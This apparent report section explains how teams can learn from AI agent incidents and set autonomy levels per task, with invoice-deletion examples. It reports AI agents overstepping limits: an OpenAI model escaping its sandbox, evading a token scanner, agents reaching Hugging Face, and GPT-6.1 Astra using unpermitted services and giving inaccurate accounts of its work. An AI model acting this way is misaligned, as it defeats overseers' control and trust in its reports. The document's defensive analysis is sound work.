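The Terraform rule closely fits the deletion of DataTalks.Club, though Anthropic doesn't say the incident prompted it. The rule might well have prevented the loss, since Alexey Grigorev had asked the agent to remove only duplicates. But he approved the command himself, and in manual mode that approval would still have been enough for it to run.

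A rule tied to a command's name can miss a different command that causes the same harm. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks that auto mode let through because the agent ran exactly what the user had requested. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote the project's source code, and in the other, a database update also dropped three tables. Neither command looked dangerous. *Shall We Approve?* proposes running each command in an isolated copy first and showing the approver what changed, which added about half a second per allowed command. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction. Before a command that could discard work, its classifier now receives information about whether there is any unsaved work to lose.

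### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI built an internal model to work alone for very long periods, and it disproved a conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes what happened when the company let a limited group of staff use the model.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a public submission. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox (the isolated environment that should have kept it off the public internet) and posted its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped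 them.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem, and evaded a scanner meant to stop it from using a login token. It openly told its user that it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was no longer enough, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had caught none of these incidents. The company paused access to the model and built new tests from them. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI says that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but gives no figures.

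OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI notes that a replay may not reproduce the original misbehaviour.

One of the low-severity misses seems to be graded too low. When a machine froze, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill there, but the command timed out before it ran. Only luck stopped it, and its potential impact depends on what else was running on that machine, which OpenAI doesn't report.

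OpenAI restored access for a limited group and said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It didn't say how many runs that covered, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention.

### Does each patch hide the next failure?

thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but argued that it had not fixed the underlying fault. The new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts and do little to stop it from trying. He doubts that the model broke out of its sandbox because it forgot an instruction, and thinks it put finishing the task ahead of what its user wanted. A company that uses each incident to "patch the marginal issue over and over", he wrote, is sitting on a "time bomb", because a more capable model will find gaps that nobody has thought to close. He also suggested that if such behaviour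 is frequent, continuing to train the same model might teach it to hide its misalignment.

OpenAI bases its case for iterative deployment on the same observation, that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do. If that is true, a company has to find some failures in use, and it is better to find them among a few monitored employees than among millions of customers. The pause is evidence that the company was willing to act on what it found. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called it a good sign that the company had taken down a popular system even though doing so hurt its own research.

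To settle the dispute, we would need to know how often the model attempts such things before and after the changes, whether or not a monitor stops it. OpenAI's July account reports only on the monitor, so thezvi's criticism holds on that evidence. In later results from OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around a barrier far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This partly answers the criticism because it suggests that a developer can reduce the attempts as well as catch them, unless Astra merely hid them better.

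Events also supported thezvi's prediction of new gaps. On the day OpenAI published its account, it traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. The break-in began in an evaluation, whereas OpenAI had built the new safeguards for internal use of the model, so it doesn't show that they failed. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that by October OpenAI was also monitoring its evaluations and main training runs. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the incident, the expanded system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems.

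An early alert helps only if someone acts on it. In September the monitor flagged another agent's unauthorised internet access within about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI then found similar earlier cases, some of which the monitor had graded too leniently. The company revised its procedures for stopping a run and added two independent blocks, either of which should be enough on its own.

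### From one entry to a safeguard

A team with one incident and no research staff can follow much the same sequence: generalise the case, write a test, add a barrier, replay the failure and watch for it to happen again.

A useful description of the invoice case is "an agent makes an irreversible change outside the environment named in its task, using a credential that happens to work there". This also fits PocketOS, where the details were quite different. "An agent deletes invoices in production" is too narrow, because the next agent may delete customer accounts, and "an agent does something harmful" is too broad to test.

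The test should include several versions of the case, with different data, credentials and wording. In some versions the deletion should be legitimate, so that the team notices if its fix blocks ordinary work. The test should also check everything the agent changed. *SNARE* (2026), a system that generates scenarios to provoke overeager behaviour, counts unrequested deletions as well as additions, because a test that looks only for new files would miss an agent that deletes too much.

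The team should run the test before it adds the barrier. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) replayed five failures from a personal log of 118, with and without the fix for each. The agent completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those the failure didn't happen even without the fix. A team that tested only the repaired version would have credited all four fixes with preventing the failure.

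The main safeguard in the invoice case is a separate production credential, which is already on the team's list of repairs. Once the team has added it, they can replay the incident in two ways. They can feed the old transcript to a monitor, which shows whether the monitor would have raised an alert and gives everyone the same evidence to examine. They can also rerun the agent, which tests the whole system but must be done many times.

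Detecting recurrence requires logging blocked attempts as well as completed incidents. After auto mode became the default inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt, which closely resembled an entry already in the log. A count of completed incidents would have shown that the barrier worked, but not that the behaviour persisted.

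### Safeguards that fit only the past

A safeguard can pass every test drawn from the log and still fail on the next incident. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects an agent's incident, contains it and writes a rule against it. The paper counts a rule as effective if it prevents the same incident in later runs. That is a reasonable minimum, but a rule could meet it just by matching the name of the file involved in the original incident.

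Over six weeks, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi found that the most common failure was documentation that agents had left out of date. Each automatic check stopped the form of this failure it was written for, but a different form appeared within one to nine days. One safeguard blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command, yet missed a real destructive command written slightly differently. The written rules for the agents roughly tripled in length over the same period. This evidence comes from one person's files, with three runs per replay, so it is more useful as a warning than as a measurement.

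The usual protection is to hold some cases back for testing. *AgentGuard* (2026) condensed 461 failed runs into 15 guardrails and tested them on 100 tasks that weren't used to write them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did something similar for auto mode. It gave Anthropic synthetic attacks that had got past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that includes the attacks Anthropic had worked on, so the result on unseen attacks is better evidence.

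A small team rarely has enough incidents to reserve many for testing. Instead, it can ask a colleague who hasn't seen the fix to write new versions of the case, or borrow scenarios from a public benchmark such as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which has 500 scenarios covering 24 kinds of overreach.

Old rules need retesting too, since a newer model may no longer make the mistake that prompted them. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests recording the model version behind each rule and a date for a retest, and found that 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Three clean runs are weak grounds for removing a safeguard, because they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. Three may be enough for a rule about punctuation in letters. The company would need hundreds of clean runs before removing the confirmation step that protects the invoices, and even then the step should probably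 stay because it takes so little effort.

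## How does a team decide how much autonomy an agent gets?

The confirmation step that protects the invoices limits the agent's autonomy only for deletions. The agent can still format a report or search the logs without asking anyone. Teams should set autonomy separately for each kind of task in each environment, because the harm an agent can do depends heavily on the task and the credential it uses. With a single level for the whole agent, a team would have to either slow down the harmless tasks or leave the most dangerous one unguarded.

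### Published scales

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces the practice back to a ten-level scale Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. For agents, it adopts a newer five-level scale based on the user's role, defined in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025).

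| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
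| L5 | Observer | The user can watch, and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. They imagine one agent working at each level with the same model, tools and request. At L1 the user plans a research report and the agent helps with single steps, while at L5 the agent delivers the finished report. They think L1 suits high-stakes expert work and L4 suits tasks with many minor decisions. L5 may be justified in a closed environment, where mistakes can't reach the outside world.

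The scale doesn't measure danger, because Feng and colleagues treat an agent's tools separately, as "agency". An agent that has only a calculator can do little harm even if it runs unattended all day, and one that constantly consults its user may still have access to a customer database. A team therefore needs to record an agent's permissions beside its level.

Their proposed test for assigning a level also leaves out harm. An evaluator runs the agent alone, then adds increasing help from a user until the agent completes enough of its tasks. The level depends on the least help the agent needs to pass. If the pass mark is 95%, an agent that cleaned up test data correctly without help in 95% of runs, but deleted live invoices in the other 5%, would qualify for L5.

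As with severity levels, an autonomy label means little unless the reader knows which scale it comes from. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' levels with an older scale by Morris and colleagues. The "consultant" is the AI at level 2 of the Morris scale, but the user at level 3 of the Feng scale. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) numbers its five levels from 0 to 4. The simpler four-step scale, from suggesting to acting freely, is enough for a team's own rules.

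### How much autonomy users grant

People seem to grant an agent more autonomy as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with its models. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but they may also be giving the agent harder work that needs more correction.

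Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built. People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, partly because approving hundreds of steps one at a time is impractical. Only 0.8% of all the calls (about 8,000) looked irreversible. A Claude model classified the calls, and Anthropic found that it tended to overstate human involvement. If the 0.8% is roughly right, almost all the actions a user sees an agent take are reversible, so that experience is a poor guide to how the agent will handle the few that are not.

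Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate. An agent that fails half the time can be useful for writing code that somebody will test, but it is too unreliable to be trusted with deleting records.

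### A decision procedure

A team can set the level for a task in four steps.

1. Classify the task by reversibility and blast radius.
2. Read the log for the rate of incidents and the worst potential impact.
3. Choose a level.
4. Write down what will raise or lower it.

In the first step, an action counts as reversible only if the team has tested a way to undo it. An email to one customer is irreversible but has a small blast radius. A change to a shared settings file may be easy to undo, but it can affect every customer before it is undone.

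To estimate the incident rate, the team should count only runs of the same kind of task with a similar set-up, and use the upper bound of the estimate. To judge the worst potential impact, the team can use a single log entry, or even another company's incident. The PocketOS incident, for example, is good evidence of what any agent could do with an overly broad token.

The table gives illustrative ceilings for the third step.

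| | Affects one customer or a test system | Affects many customers or a shared system |
|---|---|---|
| The team has tested a way to undo the action | Acts within automatic limits | Acts after approval, then within automatic limits if the log supports it |
| Nobody can undo the action | Acts after approval | Suggests, and a person carries it out |

A high incident rate is a reason to choose a level below the ceiling. However low the rate is, the team has to change the task or its barriers to raise the ceiling. The table omits "Acts freely" because that level suits only a sealed environment that contains nothing of value, and the Hugging Face incident began in an environment that OpenAI believed was sealed. The Meta case also shows that the person who carries out a suggestion needs the time and knowledge to check it.

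For the last step, the rule for clearing out test invoices might read: "The agent acts after approval. It moves to automatic limits after 300 runs without a wrong proposal, if its credential works only in staging. It returns to approval after any C3 conduct or any attempt to reach production." The team should agree on this rule before an incident happens, because afterward people who rely on the agent will make excuses for it, and people who spent the night restoring what it deleted may want to ban it from everything.

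One serious event should be enough for a team to lower an agent's autonomy level, even though raising it takes hundreds of runs. A day of unnecessary approvals does much less harm than a lost database. If the review finds that the alarm was false, the team can restore the old level at once.

A trigger can also include a deadline. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets one, with a pause if nobody clears a monitor's flag within 30 minutes. Since OpenAI's September run continued for hours after its alert, a pause that starts automatically and that a person has to lift seems safer than one that a person has to order.

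### Why an error budget is not enough

Reliability engineers already trade risk against speed by using an error budget, which is the amount of failure a team allows itself over a period. If a team promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, its budget for a 30-day month is 0.1%, or about 43 minutes of downtime. The team can keep releasing changes until the budget is used up, and then it stops risky releases and works on reliability. Google's engineers popularised the method, which settles many arguments between developers who want to move quickly and operators who want to be careful.

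An error budget works well for an agent's small mistakes, which happen often enough to track and do harm roughly in proportion to their number. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 reports a month and the team accepts formatting errors in 1% of them, a budget of 20 reports. If the agent uses up the budget, a person checks every report until the month ends.

Now suppose the team allows one permanent loss of customer data per 10,000 runs. At 200 runs a month, 10,000 runs would take more than four years. The budget would probably look untouched until the first loss used all of it, and slowing down afterwards wouldn't bring the data back. The team also couldn't confirm from clean runs alone that the agent was meeting the target, because that would take about 30,000 runs without a loss, or twelve and a half years, and the model would have changed many times by then.

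A budget can still help if it covers the events that lead up to a loss. The team could allow two reversed deletions and one failed backup a month, and require approval for every deletion once either limit is passed. It should take these counts from system logs, so that the agent doesn't lose permissions because someone reported honestly.

### The invoice case after 600 clean runs

Suppose that after the invoice deletion, the invented company has a person approve every deletion in the clean-up task. Three months later, the agent has completed 600 runs without proposing a wrong deletion, and the engineers who use it ask to drop the approvals. A run must count as clean only if the agent proposed no wrong deletions, so a wrong deletion that the reviewer stopped would still count against the agent.

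By the 3/*n* rule, the agent's rate of wrong deletions could still be as high as 0.5%, or one a month at 200 runs a month. Waiting longer lowers this upper limit only slowly.

| Clean runs | Time needed | Upper bound on the rate | Wrong deletions this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3 months | 0.5% | One a month |
| 1,200 | 6 months | 0.25% | One every two months |
| 7,200 | 3 years | 0.04% | One a year |

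If a wrong deletion could permanently destroy customers' invoices, even one a year is too many. The company therefore has to reduce the potential impact before it lets the agent take an irreversible action alone, even if the log shows no incidents.

Better backups are one way. If the old backup fails on 10% of nights, one wrong deletion a month would cause a permanent loss about every ten months. If the company now keeps seven backups, and its tests suggest that 1% of wrong deletions would be unrecoverable, the same monthly deletion would cause a permanent loss about every eight years. That assumes the backups don't fail for the same reason as the deletion, and customers would still be unable to see their invoices during each recovery.

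A scoped credential helps more. If the clean-up credential works only in staging, a wrong deletion destroys only test data, which is a Sev4 incident. The 600 clean runs are then more than enough evidence, and 60 might have been enough. With 60, the upper bound on wrong deletions would be 5% of runs, or ten a month, which might annoy the engineers but wouldn't harm a customer.

Some tasks have to change live invoices. For these, the company can make the action reversible. The agent could hide duplicate invoices instead of erasing them, and a separate job could erase them 30 days later. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works in a similar way. The same agent might then have three levels of autonomy.

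| Task | Barriers | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old test invoices | Staging-only credential | Acts within automatic limits |
| Hide duplicate live invoices | 50 invoices per run; 30-day delay; tested restore | Acts after approval for 300 clean runs, then within automatic limits |
| Erase live invoices for good | None that could undo the action | Suggests, and a billing engineer carries it out |

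After 300 clean runs, the upper bound for the second task is 1%, or two bad runs a month. Each bad run could hide at most 50 invoices until somebody restored them. The company may well accept that risk in return for the time saved.

### What restriction costs

Approvals slow people down. Anthropic reports that customers on its business plans who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. Anthropic sells the product, and the customers who adopted auto mode may already have been more productive, so the effect of removing approval prompts could be smaller.

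Approvals also tire reviewers. By August 2026, Claude Code's users were accepting 97% of requests to run a command or change a file, but rejecting 39% of its plans. They may have rejected many plans for being poor rather than dangerous. Still, the gap suggests that people think more carefully about a few large decisions than about a stream of small ones. A team would do better to require approval only for the plan and any irreversible step, and rely on automatic limits for the rest.

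People work around restrictions they find tedious. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users had turned off permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were getting tired of prompts and bypassing them entirely. A strict rule that people evade can be worse than a looser one they follow, because managers believe someone is checking when no one is.

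Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production.

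### Amazon's sign-off rule

Amazon reportedly responded to its retail outages by adding human review. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that a note for the company's March meeting, written by senior vice president Dave Treadwell, required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off* also describes senior engineers as the people who approve the changes, although its headline extends the rule to them.

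Amazon denied introducing any such rule and said the meeting was a regular, optional one. The note may have described a plan that Amazon later dropped. None of the reports gives figures for outages or releases afterwards, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the rule took effect or whether it worked.

As reported, the rule depends on the engineer's rank and tools, not on what the change could damage. It would treat a corrected spelling mistake the same as a change to the checkout. An engineer could avoid it by not mentioning the AI tool. It might also have missed the one incident that Amazon linked to AI, because the engineer there followed bad advice and AI hadn't written the code.

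The rule is at least quick to introduce. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the note listed "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" among the contributing factors. A blunt rule is defensible for a few weeks while a company works out a better one.

Having senior engineers review every AI-assisted change would take a lot of their time. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* objects that Amazon wants more oversight from fewer people. If 20 engineers each make three AI-assisted changes a day, and a proper review takes ten minutes, the reviews would take ten hours a day, more than one senior engineer could do. Limiting review to changes that are hard to undo, or that affect checkout, would give reviewers time to read them properly.

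### OpenAI's September decisions

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached the public internet through a gap in a network filter. OpenAI had considered the run safe because it assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. It stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI could end the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses).

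Training resumed on 1 October, without internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses. The escapes are the best evidence that the pause was useful, because they showed that the original gap was not the only way out.

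There is less evidence that the repaired system is secure. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out harder routes. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

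OpenAI restored its agents' permissions after changing their environment, as the invented company should do with its invoices. OpenAI was stricter with the model that had got out, saying it would not resume training it even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model also gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

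Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less likely to give up before finishing a task, but sometimes turned to outside tools or services without permission, even when this could be unsafe. Its greater persistence may help explain the problem. Jain said it was hard to train an agent to push through obstacles and also stay within its permitted scope.

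OpenAI could have released the model at a lower autonomy level. That would have been reasonable if overreach were the only problem, but it is a weak remedy for inaccurate reporting, because a user who approves an agent's next step often relies on the agent's account of earlier steps. If that account is wrong, the approval offers little protection.

OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions and planned to investigate what had gone wrong, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. The release suggests that OpenAI was satisfied with the new version, but a customer should still test it before giving it the old version's permissions.

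### When the model changes

A new model may stay within its limits better or worse than the one it replaces. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor and that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse. So a team can't assume that the permissions it gave an old model are safe for the new one.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue a certificate capping an agent's autonomy level. The certificate would cover only a specific combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate it, although renewal after a minor update could be quick. In their example, an agent gets a new tool that can alter a database, so it should now ask for approval in situations that didn't arise before.

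Resetting everything after each update can severely limit how much evidence a team collects about any one version. Suppose the invented company's supplier replaces the model every two months. At 200 runs a month, each version completes only 400 runs, so even a perfect record never brings the upper bound below 0.75%. If the company doesn't reset, it relies on evidence about a model it no longer uses.

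Barriers largely solve this problem, because a credential that works only in staging blocks deletions in production whichever model the agent uses. A task whose harm is limited by tested barriers can keep its autonomy level if the new model passes the tests drawn from the incident log. A task whose safety depends on the agent's good conduct should go back to requiring approval. If the agent gets a new tool, a wider credential or a new environment, the team should reclassify its tasks, even if the model is the same.

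The company can shorten the trial by giving the new model sealed copies of a few hundred recent tasks while the old model continues the live work. This would expose common faults within days. It would be weaker evidence about rare faults, especially if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

### Who should decide?

The engineers who want to drop the invoice approvals know the agent best, but they would also save the most time from dropping them. The person responsible for the invoices should therefore set the agent's maximum level of autonomy. The agent's team can choose any level within that limit, and whoever is on call should be able to lower the level immediately without asking anyone. The person responsible for the invoices and the agent's team should both have to agree before anyone raises it again.

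Software settings can help enforce this. Anthropic lets administrators set Claude Code's default permission mode for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off, so the choice doesn't have to be left to each user.

A team should disregard an agent's arguments for wider access. Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. If an agent reports that it needs another credential, the owner should decide from the task and the log, and trust the request no more than one from a stranger.

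Companies that develop the most capable models have a larger conflict of interest, because a pause delays their own products. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Feng and colleagues suggest that their certificates could be issued by government agencies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or by non-profits such as METR. For the company with the invoices, a colleague from another team who doesn't need the agent would be independent enough.
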